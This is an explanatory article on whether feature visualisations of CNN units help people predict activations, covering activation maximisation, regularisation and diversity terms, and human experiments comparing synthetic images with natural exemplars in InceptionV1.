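# Do feature visualisations help people predict what activates a CNN unit? Synthetic images compared with natural exemplars

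## Feature maps and the dispute over how to show what they respond to

Feature visualisation, which dates from 2009, is a technique for showing people what one small part of an image-recognition network responds to. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until that part responds very strongly. By 2020 researchers had used the resulting pictures to build detailed accounts of how networks work internally, but nobody had tested in a controlled experiment whether people who look at the pictures can then predict what the network will do. A series of studies between 2020 and 2024 tested this and compared the synthetic pictures with ordinary photographs that also produce a strong response and take far less work to obtain.

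### From an image to a single number

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and turns it, through a long chain of simple arithmetic, into an output, usually a guess at what the image shows. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights. It runs through labelled photographs and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The example network in *Deep Neural Networks* (Kriegeskorte, 2015), a review for vision scientists, learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

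A CNN computes in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. The basic operation is convolution, which uses a small grid of weights called a filter. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The network multiplies each pixel in a three-by-three patch by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. If the patch has uniform brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. If it is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The network applies the filter across the whole image, and the resulting grid of sums is a feature map, with high values wherever the image has such an edge.

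A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. Filters in later layers take the previous layer's maps as input, which lets them respond to combinations of features, such as edges that form curves, or curves and textures that form parts of objects. Kriegeskorte describes a progression from simple edges in early layers to faces, bodies and cars in later ones. Researchers also call a feature map a channel or, when they treat it as a single thing to explain, a unit.

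The number a unit produces is its activation, but a feature map holds a great many numbers for each image. In the second layer of Kriegeskorte's example network, every map has 27 × 27 = 729 of them. Anyone who wants to rank photographs by how strongly a unit responds needs one number per photograph, and the usual choice is the mean over all positions:

A = (1/N) · Σ a(x, y)

Here a(x, y) is the map's value at position (x, y) and N is the number of positions. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), the first human test of these pictures, summarised units in this way, and later studies did the same. The mean ignores where in the image something appears, which suits a filter that is the same everywhere. It also doesn't distinguish between a strong response in a small area and a weak response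 over a large one. In a map of 729 positions, a value of 729 at one spot and 0 elsewhere gives the same mean as a value of 1 at every spot, so a picture covered in a faint texture can have the same mean as a picture with one small, perfect instance of it. Networks of this kind replace negative values with 0 before they pass a map on, but Borowski and colleagues read the values before that step. An activation can therefore fall below 0, and a unit has images at the bottom of its range that are as distinctive as those at the top.

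Most work on feature visualisation uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built this 22-layer network for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, where it set a new state of the art (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). Its characteristic component, the inception module, runs four branches in parallel on the same input. Three have filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth, the pooling branch, starts by keeping only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. The module then stacks the maps from all four branches into one output. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains that the mixture of sizes lets the network recognise small and large patterns within the same layer. The network has nine of these modules in sequence, named mixed3a, mixed3b,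 mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. A label such as "mixed4a, unit 143" identifies one of several thousand feature maps.

### Photographs or synthetic images

A person can't tell what a unit deep inside the network responds to by reading its weights. Two common methods use example images instead. The simple one is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, which are called its natural exemplars. The other is to optimise a synthetic image to activate the unit strongly.

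Suppose a unit responds to feathers. Its natural exemplars will show whole birds, along with branches and sky, because that is how feathers appear in photographs. A synthetic image for the same unit might show only feather texture filling the frame. Someone who had seen only the natural exemplars might wrongly predict that the unit would respond strongly to the silhouette of a distant gull and not at all to a feather boa.

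Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, preferred synthetic images to dataset examples mainly because optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that "merely correlate with the causes". Photographs that show beaks usually show feathers too, whether or not the unit responds to beaks. Optimisation changes pixels only in directions that raise the activation, so it should leave out whatever does not contribute. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with four units from mixed4a, showing each unit's photographs beside its synthetic image, with a question underneath: "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?", "Clouds—or fluffiness?", "Buildings—or sky?" Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave a similar example. Dogs' eyes nearly always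 appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or the face.

In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that photographs have a big advantage, since a researcher can look at images from the whole range of activations, whereas optimisation generally yields one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one. Unit 143 in mixed4a shows how much this can matter. A single synthetic image of this unit contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers added a diversity term, which pushes synthetic images to differ from one another, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. These images suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including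 one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of content. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such units are hard to illustrate with either real or synthetic images, because one image of a cat doesn't show that the unit also responds to cars. Borowski and colleagues trace the term to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which argued that meaningful algorithms can be found in a network's weights by studying the connections between its units. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to curves and concluded that they have no meaningful second function.

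### Doubts before the first experiment

The causal argument assumes that the picture comes from the network, but much of it comes from constraints that researchers add. Unconstrained optimisation produces an image full of fine noise, which activates the unit strongly but in which people cannot recognise anything. Researchers make the images legible by adding regularisers, constraints that favour smoother or more natural-looking images. Olah and colleagues described a spectrum of these constraints, from unconstrained optimisation to searching for photographs. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images with little connection to real use. Strong constraints produce realistic images but reintroduce those correlations. With the strongest kind, a learned model of what photographs look like, it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the network and which from the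 constraint. Making a synthetic image readable therefore makes it more like a photograph and weakens some of the case that it isolates causes.

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, objected on similar grounds that visualisation presupposes regularisation, a technical interpretation that comes before any human one. Borowski and colleagues raised the more radical possibility that the features driving a CNN are imperceptible to people, since changes to an image that people cannot see are sometimes enough to change a network's answer. In that case, the noisy visualisations would be accurate, and the legible ones would be translations of them into a form people can recognise.

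Another doubt is whether the units shown in papers are typical. Kriegeskorte warned in 2015 that the units in a figure of 20 examples had been chosen because they confirmed a bias towards interpretable units, and that such units might be "the exception rather than the rule". The pictures in that figure came from a method that starts with a photograph and traces back which parts of it drove the unit, so the warning applies to natural exemplars as much as to synthetic images. Olah and colleagues published visualisations of every InceptionV1 channel in an appendix, so readers can check the units that were not selected, but the examples that persuade people are mostly the selected ones. Kriegeskorte also doubted that any single image could represent a unit deep in a network. If matching against one template were enough to compute the response, the network would not need its many layers, so a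 viewer has to consider many images that drive the unit.

A synthetic image shows where a unit's activation function has its maximum, which reveals very little about the rest of the function. For example, a unit might reach 10 on its ideal image of feathers and 7 on wire mesh. The optimisation would produce feathers and never show the mesh, although a photograph of a fence would activate the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues mention this risk, that features which elicit, say, 70% of the maximal activation go undetected.

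The image that activates a unit most strongly can even look unlike everything that activates the unit in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell a thought experiment by the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár about a unit that responds to random noise, like television static. Suppose the unit's activation measures how probable an image is as a sample of such noise, with every pixel varying independently around mid-grey. The most probable single image has every pixel exactly at mid-grey, so optimisation returns a plain grey square. Yet real samples are far from that square. An image with 224 × 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number varies with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples lie about √150,528 ≈ 388 units from the grey square. A person who had seen only the grey square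 would not guess that the unit responds to static. The example shows that such a mismatch is possible, though no one has claimed that InceptionV1 contains a unit like this.

Leavitt and Morcos more broadly criticised the field's reliance on intuition. They argued that a striking graphic can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it is faithful to the network, and that few researchers ran controlled experiments with people to find out. Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image said to matter most for a network's decision, were a good precedent for this concern. They also looked convincing, but one group found that many of the methods gave nearly the same map after all of the network's weights had been reset at random, and two experiments with human participants found that the maps improved people's predictions of a network's output only weakly or not at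 all. No one had yet put feature visualisations through a comparable test. Cammarata and colleagues, who are proponents of feature visualisations, call reading them "a bit of a skill", which leaves open how much a newcomer gets from them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still judges interpretability methods by Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable claims.

Leavitt and Morcos also asked whether single units matter to the network at all. In their earlier experiments, networks trained to have units less selective for particular classes of image worked about as well as before, and sometimes better. These results bear on whether units are worth explaining. They do not address the narrower question of whether a given picture explains a given unit, which experiments can settle.

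The experiment uses forward simulation, a method Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will compute. Here the explanation is a set of reference images for one unit, either synthetic or natural, and the inputs are two new photographs, called query images. After seeing the reference images, participants choose the query image they think activates the unit more strongly. Guessing gives 50% correct. If synthetic images isolate the causes of a response, people who study them should do clearly better than that, and at least as well as people who study natural images. Participants need no knowledge of neural networks. The project page for *Exemplary Natural Images* (2020) describes the task as deciding which of two pictures is more similar to the strongly activating ones at the side of the screen.

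## How the synthetic and natural reference images are made

Researchers find both kinds of reference image by searching for inputs that give a unit an extreme mean activation. Natural exemplars come from a fixed collection of photographs. A synthetic image could be any image the pixel grid can hold, which is too many to try one by one, so researchers start from an arbitrary image and change it in small steps that make the activation more extreme.

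### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed this stepwise search and called it activation maximisation. They had first considered collecting the existing inputs that activated a unit most, but they saw no clear way to decide how many to keep or to work out what those inputs had in common. They therefore dropped the restriction to existing images and looked for

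I* = the image I with the highest A(I), among all images with ‖I‖ = ρ

Here A(I) is the unit's activation for image I, and ‖I‖ is the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The norm must be fixed at some value ρ because higher contrast alone can raise a unit's response, so without this limit the search might never end.

For a unit in a CNN, the procedure runs as follows:

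1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the unit's mean activation A.
3. Compute the gradient of A with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives how fast A would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image and return to step 2.

In their survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write step 4 as

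I_new = I + ε · ∂A/∂I

where ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error. Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but training adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the image changes. To get an image that activates the unit very weakly, researchers subtract the gradient instead of adding it.

The vertical-edge filter, with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right, is a simple example. For a single three-by-three patch, the gradient is the filter itself, since brightening a pixel on the right raises the response and brightening one on the left lowers it. If the patch starts as a uniform mid-grey (0.5) and the step size is 0.1, one step darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right column to 0.6, which raises the response from 0 to 0.6. After five steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the response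 is 3. Erhan and colleagues noted that the best input for a first-layer unit is a copy of its filter. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer has to recalculate it at every step.

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on small networks without convolutions, trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started the search for each unit from nine different random images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, although a deep unit's activation could in principle have many separate peaks.

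This objective does not limit how strongly the image activates other units. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a classifier's output unit for the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image optimised for this unit will probably also activate the unit for the impala, because the two animals look alike. A synthetic image can therefore show what activates a unit without showing what distinguishes that unit from others in its layer, and so can a natural exemplar.

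### Why plain ascent produces noise, and the remedies

On large networks, this procedure alone produces unrecognisable noise, which led researchers to add regularisers. Nguyen and colleagues show one such noise image that a well-known classifier labels "bell pepper".

*Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article whose method the human studies later tested, traces part of this noise to how gradients travel back through the network. Many layers shrink the image. A three-by-three filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels four times and others only once. A pooling step passes the gradient back only to the pixel with the highest value in its neighbourhood. Neighbouring pixels can therefore receive very different gradients, and the ascent gradually builds a checkerboard pattern into the image. The article presents this as an important but incomplete explanation.

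Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image a little at every step, removes noise but also weakens real edges, which many units respond to. Olah and colleagues mainly used two other methods for the images in their article.

One way to reduce noise was to transform the image at random before each step. Each transformation padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. A noise pattern that activates the unit only when its dots line up exactly with the network's pixel grid loses much of its effect after a small shift, while a stripe or an eye remains almost as effective. Over thousands of steps, the shapes that survive these changes accumulate and the noise largely cancels out.

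The other remedy is to run the ascent in different coordinates. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the broad waves have far more energy than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues optimised the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves much more than the fine ones. They also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs, and switched to colour coordinates that are uncorrelated.

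This change of coordinates does not move any peaks, but it changes how fast the ascent moves in each direction, and so which peak it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also constrains the result. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was only slow. However, the new coordinates also seemed to reduce noise with every other constraint switched off, which suggests that they are a constraint themselves. The distinction matters because constraints weaken the case that synthetic images isolate causes.

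The full procedure ran for 2,560 steps, and researchers still use its main elements. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions in a network's activation space instead of single units. It reports that plain optimisation often produces fine-grained artefacts, and it uses the random transformations used in 2017 to counter them.

The constraints can also change what a synthetic image shows. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of image generators, weak constraints gave a muddy, crowd-like texture for one feature. Stronger random transformations gave a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the photographs that activated the feature. The stronger constraint seems to have helped the search escape a poor local peak. This was only one feature, though, and the researchers needed the photographs to check the result.

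Even with these remedies, synthetic images don't look like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most such constraints reproduce only the local statistics of natural images. An image for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. The network may never have learned the overall shape, or adding more pieces may just be an easy way to raise the activation.

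### Keeping nine synthetic images different

The human studies usually showed nine synthetic images of a unit at once. Separate runs from different noise would often give near-copies, as Erhan and colleagues had found in small networks. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising a whole batch of images together and adding the diversity term, C. For nine images, the objective is to maximise

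A(I₁) + A(I₂) + … + A(I₉) + λ · C

C = − Σ cos(G_p, G_q), summed over all pairs of different images p and q

G_p is a table of numbers that describes image p. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional to each other and 0 when they have nothing in common, so C is lowest when all the images are alike. The diversity weight λ sets how much variety counts relative to activation. The table itself, called a Gram matrix, has one entry for every pair of feature maps i and j in the layer:

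G(i, j) = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y), summed over all positions

An entry is large when both maps respond strongly in the same places. Suppose a layer has only two maps and two positions, left and right. If both maps have the value 1 on the left and 0 on the right, all four entries of the table are 1. Moving the content to the right leaves the table unchanged, so the two images have a cosine of 1 and count as identical. If instead one map responds on the left and the other on the right, the table becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, and its cosine with the original table is 2/(2 × √2) ≈ 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features but not changes of position. Olah and colleagues borrowed the measure from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting.

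Olah and colleagues warned that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ, can bring in unrelated content, such as eyes. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody knows how different two images should be, or by what measure. Borowski and colleagues may have seen a problem with the diversity term in one unit of the earliest inception module, which seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Its natural exemplars showed this clearly, but the lines in its synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues thought the diversity term might have contributed, together with the published InceptionV1 settings, which they used throughout and which nobody had adapted to that layer.

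### Choosing the photographs

Borowski and colleagues took the natural exemplars from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They resized each photograph, cropped it to a central square of 224 × 224 pixels and computed the unit's mean activation. They then ranked the photographs by this activation. They planned to take 200 photographs from each end of the ranking and divide each group of 200 into 20 sets of ten, with nine references and one query per set.

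They divided the 200 photographs by rank into ten bins of 20, shuffled each bin and gave every set one photograph from each bin. If the ten strongest had gone into one set and the next ten into another, some participants would have seen more extreme images than others. The query was to come from the most extreme bin, to make the right answer as clear as possible.

With 20 sets, the result for a unit did not depend on a few odd photographs. A participant could also judge the same unit once with synthetic references and once with natural ones, without seeing the same query images twice. But the answers varied more, because some sets were harder than others.

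After the experiments, Borowski and colleagues found an error in their code. It had put every 10th photograph into the same set instead of every 20th, so the sets drew on only 110 different photographs at each end of the ranking, not 200. As a result, the strongly activating queries came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20, though the weakly activating queries still came from the bottom 20. Rank 110 is still within the top 0.22% of the 50,000 photographs. The error may have made the task slightly harder, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between synthetic and natural references, because the queries came from the same ranks for both.

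Later studies ranked more photographs. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues used 599,552 photographs from ImageNet's training set, about half of the total. For each unit, the 20 most activating photographs became queries and the next 180 became references. These 200 photographs, divided into 20 sets of ten, were about the top 0.03% of the pool. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) instead took the references from the top 180 and the queries from the next 20. All of these experiments used photographs from the top end of a unit's activation range for both references and queries.

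### The tenfold gap in activation

Both searches are for extreme activations, but Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those of the natural exemplars, in both the positive and negative directions. By comparison, the activations produced by the photographs chosen for a unit hardly differed from one another.

Part of the gap probably comes from using the mean. For the feather unit, the sky and branches in a photograph add little to the mean, whereas feathers that fill the frame add to it at every position. Optimisation can also exaggerate the texture beyond anything in a photograph.

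The gap in activation complicates the comparison between the two kinds of reference, because participants who see synthetic references have to judge photographs using images that activate the unit more strongly than any photograph does. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation once the activation roughly matched that of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more like photographs than ordinary synthetic images do, and they had much weaker colour contrast and contained hardly any recognisable features.

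This outcome makes sense if the optimisation passes the activation level of natural images while the synthetic image is still mostly noise. Two images can therefore activate a unit equally without being equally informative to a person, and this method could not produce synthetic images that were both legible and matched to natural images in activation. Borowski and colleagues used the fully optimised images in their experiments, which gave the synthetic method a better chance but kept the tenfold gap in activation. The network may also process images this far outside the natural range along a different path, a possibility that later work examined.

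### Adapting the method to other networks

Researchers had tuned the settings of feature visualisation mostly on InceptionV1. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks, they found that the same settings did not work well for all of them. The best settings, which they judged by eye, depended on the network and on the unit's place in it, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer.

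Judging by the formula, one reason for this may be that the diversity term, a sum of cosines, has the same fixed range in every network, while the scale of activations varies. A diversity weight of 1 would have almost no effect on a unit whose activation reaches 500, but it could overwhelm one whose activation reaches 0.5. The number of steps also depends on the weight, because a larger weight slows the ascent. Using the same settings for every network might have made some seem harder to interpret only because the settings suited them badly.

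The random transformations raise a similar problem. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) applied the 2017 method to a different CNN and had to vary the random shifts by depth. It used no shifts in some early blocks, shifts of 4 pixels in some deeper blocks and the standard 16 in the rest. The study aimed for a high activation at the central position rather than a high mean over the whole map, and large shifts made this unreliable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) says more broadly that earlier methods failed to give interpretable images for larger networks such as ResNets. Newer methods such as MACO and *VITAL* (2025) try to solve this problem.

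Zimmermann and colleagues kept the 2017 method in their 2023 study but set the diversity weight separately for each unit. They first recorded the highest and lowest activations that any photograph produced. They then made synthetic images without the diversity term and confirmed that these produced more extreme activations than the photographs. Next they tried a weight of 1 and repeatedly multiplied it by 10 until the images no longer activated the unit as strongly as the best photograph. Finally, they used six steps of binary search to estimate the largest weight that would work, each time testing a value between the largest weight that had worked so far and the smallest that had failed.

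Suppose that weights of 1, 10 and 100 work and 1,000 fails, so the limit lies between 100 and 1,000. The next test is at the midpoint, 550. If that works, the limit lies between 550 and 1,000, and the next test is at 775. Six such steps shrink the interval from 900 to about 14. The researchers kept the largest weight that had worked, so the final images always activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

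They also replaced the fixed number of steps with a stopping rule. Every run took at least 2,500 steps. The gradient should shrink as an image approaches a peak, so the program averaged the gradient's size over a long window of recent steps. It stopped when this average was larger than in the previous window, a sign that the ascent was no longer making steady progress.

Generating a single batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card, depending mostly on how many feature maps the layer had, since the Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of maps. The example above needs eleven batches (one without the diversity term, four to find the range and six to narrow it down), which would take between 22 minutes and more than 16 hours for one unit. Finding natural exemplars takes only one pass of the photographs through the network, because that pass can record the activations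 of every unit.

Per-unit tuning makes the comparison between networks fairer, but it doesn't guarantee the most helpful pictures. It increases the weight on variety until the synthetic images are about to activate the unit less than the best photograph does, and nobody checked whether people find the resulting images easier to read than less varied ones. If strong pressure for variety adds irrelevant content, as Olah and colleagues warned, this tuning could put synthetic images at a disadvantage. The tenfold gap measured in 2020 also may not apply to the 2023 images, because the tuning brings their activation close to that of the best photograph.

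Two of the nine networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across the image. The usual method gave no coherent images for these networks. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues had produced legible ones in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) by targeting a particular kind of layer and adding several constraints, including random noise on every pixel that faded to nothing over 400 steps. Zimmermann and colleagues argued that this noise effectively turned the method into a random search for activating images, and they found that the images became unintelligible again when they reduced or removed it. They therefore tested the transformers with natural exemplars only and made synthetic images for the other seven networks.

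Their description of the method is debatable, because the formula that Ghiasi and colleagues give adds noise to temporary copies of the image, eight at each step, not to the image itself. The ascent still follows a gradient, averaged over these copies, which is similar to using the random shifts and rotations of 2017. Still, if a picture is legible only when made with one particular kind of noise, its appearance depends heavily on the method. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adding noise improved the images for some features of an image generator and spoiled those for others, so the researchers decided for each feature whether to use it.

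## The two-choice task and the first laboratory results

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments to test whether synthetic or natural reference images better help people predict what activates a unit. They released the work in October 2020 and presented it in May 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Participants sat in a darkened chamber, where a chin rest kept them 60 cm from the screen.

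### One trial

Each trial concerns one unit. In the standard layout, nine images that activate the unit very weakly appear on the left, and nine that activate it very strongly appear on the right. These 18 reference images are either all synthetic or all natural. Two photographs, the query images, appear in the centre. One comes from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit strongly.

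Suppose the unit responds most to feathers and least to smooth metal. With natural references, the participant might see nine photographs of birds on the right, nine of cars and kettles on the left, and an owl and a saucepan in the centre. With synthetic references, the right side would show nine feathery textures and the left side nine images optimised to activate the unit as weakly as possible. The centre would still show two photographs, because people trying to explain a network mostly want to know how it responds to real images. Using photographs there might favour natural references, but that is a separate question.

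Each query image comes with the numbers 1 ("not confident"), 2 ("somewhat confident") and 3 ("very confident"). The participant chooses an image by clicking one of its numbers, so a single click records both the choice and the confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records the response time. A green frame then marks the correct image.

This feedback gave participants a chance to improve. In interviews afterwards, they mentioned looking for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects, and most said they had changed their strategy along the way. Lay participants in particular said the feedback had helped them find new strategies. The scores therefore come from people with some practice at the task, which someone who comes across a feature visualisation in an article doesn't get.

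The experimenter told lay participants that the images on one side were a computer program's "favorite images" and those on the other side were not. The experimenter then asked which of the two images in the centre would also be a favourite.

To check that people were paying attention, Borowski and colleagues mixed in catch trials, in which one of the query images was a copy of a reference image, making the answer obvious. Participants got 2 of 180 catch trials wrong in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, whereas they would have got about half wrong by clicking at random. The researchers therefore kept all of the data.

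### Forward simulation with a unit inside the network

The task is a form of forward simulation, in which people predict a network's response and their predictions are checked against its actual response. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this method in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, alongside a simpler test in which people choose the better of two explanations. Applied to feature visualisation, the simpler test would measure whether people prefer synthetic images or photographs, and they could choose an attractive but misleading image.

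Earlier experiments of this type asked people to predict a model's final decision, such as whether it would label a photograph "bell pepper". People can often guess this because they recognise the pepper themselves. Borowski and colleagues were the first to ask about units in the middle of a network. A practical advantage is that people have no such knowledge about a unit like 342 in mixed4d, so they depend much more on the reference images.

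In another task, participants compared two images instead of predicting the activation for one. Hardly anyone could tell from a picture of feathers whether an owl would produce an activation of 3 or 30, but many could tell that it would produce a higher one than a saucepan.

The comparison also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions. If participants saw one photograph at a time and had to say whether it activated the unit strongly, those who said yes more readily would get more of the strongly activating photographs right and more of the weakly activating ones wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the rate of correct yes answers can therefore change because people become more or less willing to say yes, even if they are no better at telling the images apart. This willingness has no effect in the two-choice task because nobody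 can say yes to both images. A participant could still favour one position on the screen, but that would not give either kind of reference image an advantage.

Researchers have run forward simulation in many forms, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Hase and Bansal, called for agreement on a proper procedure. Without one, the difference between a score of 82% in one study and 70% in another may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the explanations. The meaningful comparisons are between conditions in the same experiment.

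### Why the query images are extreme

Borowski and colleagues wanted to estimate the most that reference images could help, so they made the task as easy as they could. They therefore took the two query images from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. In the standard layout, only 20 photographs from each end served as queries, so more than 99.9% of the 50,000 photographs could never appear as a query for that unit.

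A high score shows that people can tell a unit's strongest images from its weakest, but most photographs lie in between. For example, a unit might respond to feathers and, less strongly, to wire mesh. If photographs of birds fill its top ranks, wire mesh will never appear as a query, and a participant who doesn't know that the unit responds to mesh can still score 100%. Borowski and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for less extreme queries, and planned to test pairs of photographs with more similar activations.

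Participants can also choose correctly without being able to say what the unit responds to. They only need to notice that one photograph looks more like the images on the right, perhaps because of its colour. When the researchers looked through individual trials, correct answers often surprised them, and they could not tell how participants had reached those answers.

The score also doesn't measure how useful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing two networks. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the strongest evidence for an explanation method comes from experts using it in real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. They saw simplified tasks as a cheaper way to test general qualities of an explanation with ordinary people. Borowski (2022), whose doctoral thesis *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* covers these experiments, concluded that a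 claim about an explanation method has to match the experiment behind it. By that standard, the two-choice task supports claims about predicting responses to extreme photographs. It does not test whether a researcher who studies synthetic images will find a fault in a network or work out how its units fit together.

### Experiment I

Ten people familiar with CNNs took part in the first experiment. They judged 45 units from InceptionV1. The researchers chose 36 of these at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the network's nine modules, and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Every participant judged each unit once with synthetic references, once with natural references and once with no references, and saw different query images each time. This made 135 main trials per person and 450 answers per condition. The order of the synthetic and natural trials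 varied between participants so that practice would not consistently favour one kind of reference.

Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and in 92 ± 2% with natural references, where ± means two standard errors. Without references, they scored close to 50%.

The trials without references were necessary because the query images alone might have revealed the answer. People might have guessed, for example, that a unit would respond more to a busy photograph than to a plain one. Participants scored close to chance in these trials, so such guesses can't have helped much, and almost all of their success in the other trials came from the reference images.

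These results count against the most radical doubt about feature visualisation, that the features driving a CNN might be imperceptible to people. Participants who saw legible synthetic images could predict responses to new photographs far better than chance. But people made more than twice as many errors with synthetic images as with photographs (18% against 8%), which suggests that synthetic images do not isolate the causes of a response better than photographs do. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

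On trials they answered correctly, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural references than with synthetic ones. Taking more time therefore can't explain their higher accuracy with natural references.

On correct trials, participants also reported being very confident much more often with natural references. This is weaker evidence that photographs are more informative, because their familiarity alone may make them feel easier to judge. Still, participants' answers were also more accurate with natural references.

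At the end of the experiment, each participant repeated six trials from each condition, the three with the highest confidence ratings and the three with the lowest. People mostly gave the same answer as before when they had either kind of reference, and were less consistent without references. This suggests that they were not choosing at random, but many said they remembered the trials, and the feedback had already shown them the answers. Memory probably also explains why scores improved most in the repeated trials without references, since participants had little else to base their answers on.

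The ± figures describe only how much participants differed. Testing more people on the same 45 units would make these figures smaller, but it would not show whether those units were typical of the several thousand in the network. A second experiment tested new layouts and, because it used other units, also helped check whether the first results applied beyond the original 45.

### Experiment II and answers by elimination

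After Experiment I, a few participants said that the weakly activating references had been crucial because they made it possible to answer by elimination. Suppose the nine images on the right are a confusing mixture and the nine on the left all show smooth metal. A participant who can't find anything in common on the right can still see that the saucepan belongs with the images on the left, and so correctly choose the owl without learning anything about feathers.

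Borowski and colleagues therefore varied the layout in Experiment II. Participants saw one strongly activating image, one strongly and one weakly activating image, nine strongly activating images, or nine of each. Ten of the 23 participants were familiar with CNNs and 13 were lay people, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Each participant answered 20 main trials for each combination of layout and reference type, 160 in total.

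The researchers drew the 80 units in this experiment from five of the nine modules and divided them into four sets of 20. Each participant saw a different set with each layout. The researchers changed the pairing of sets and layouts from one participant to the next, so no layout always had the easiest units.

With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73 ± 4% when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic (the paper's abstract gives 65%). With nine images of each kind, they scored 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images. They also scored higher with photographs in the other two layouts. Adding weakly activating images and showing nine images instead of one tended to raise scores, especially with photographs.

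The advantage of photographs remained when the screen showed no weakly activating references, so elimination cannot fully explain it. Elimination may still have contributed to the high scores in the full layout. The score of 91% with nine images of each kind measures how well people use examples from both ends of a unit's range, which is a broader skill than recognising what activates the unit.

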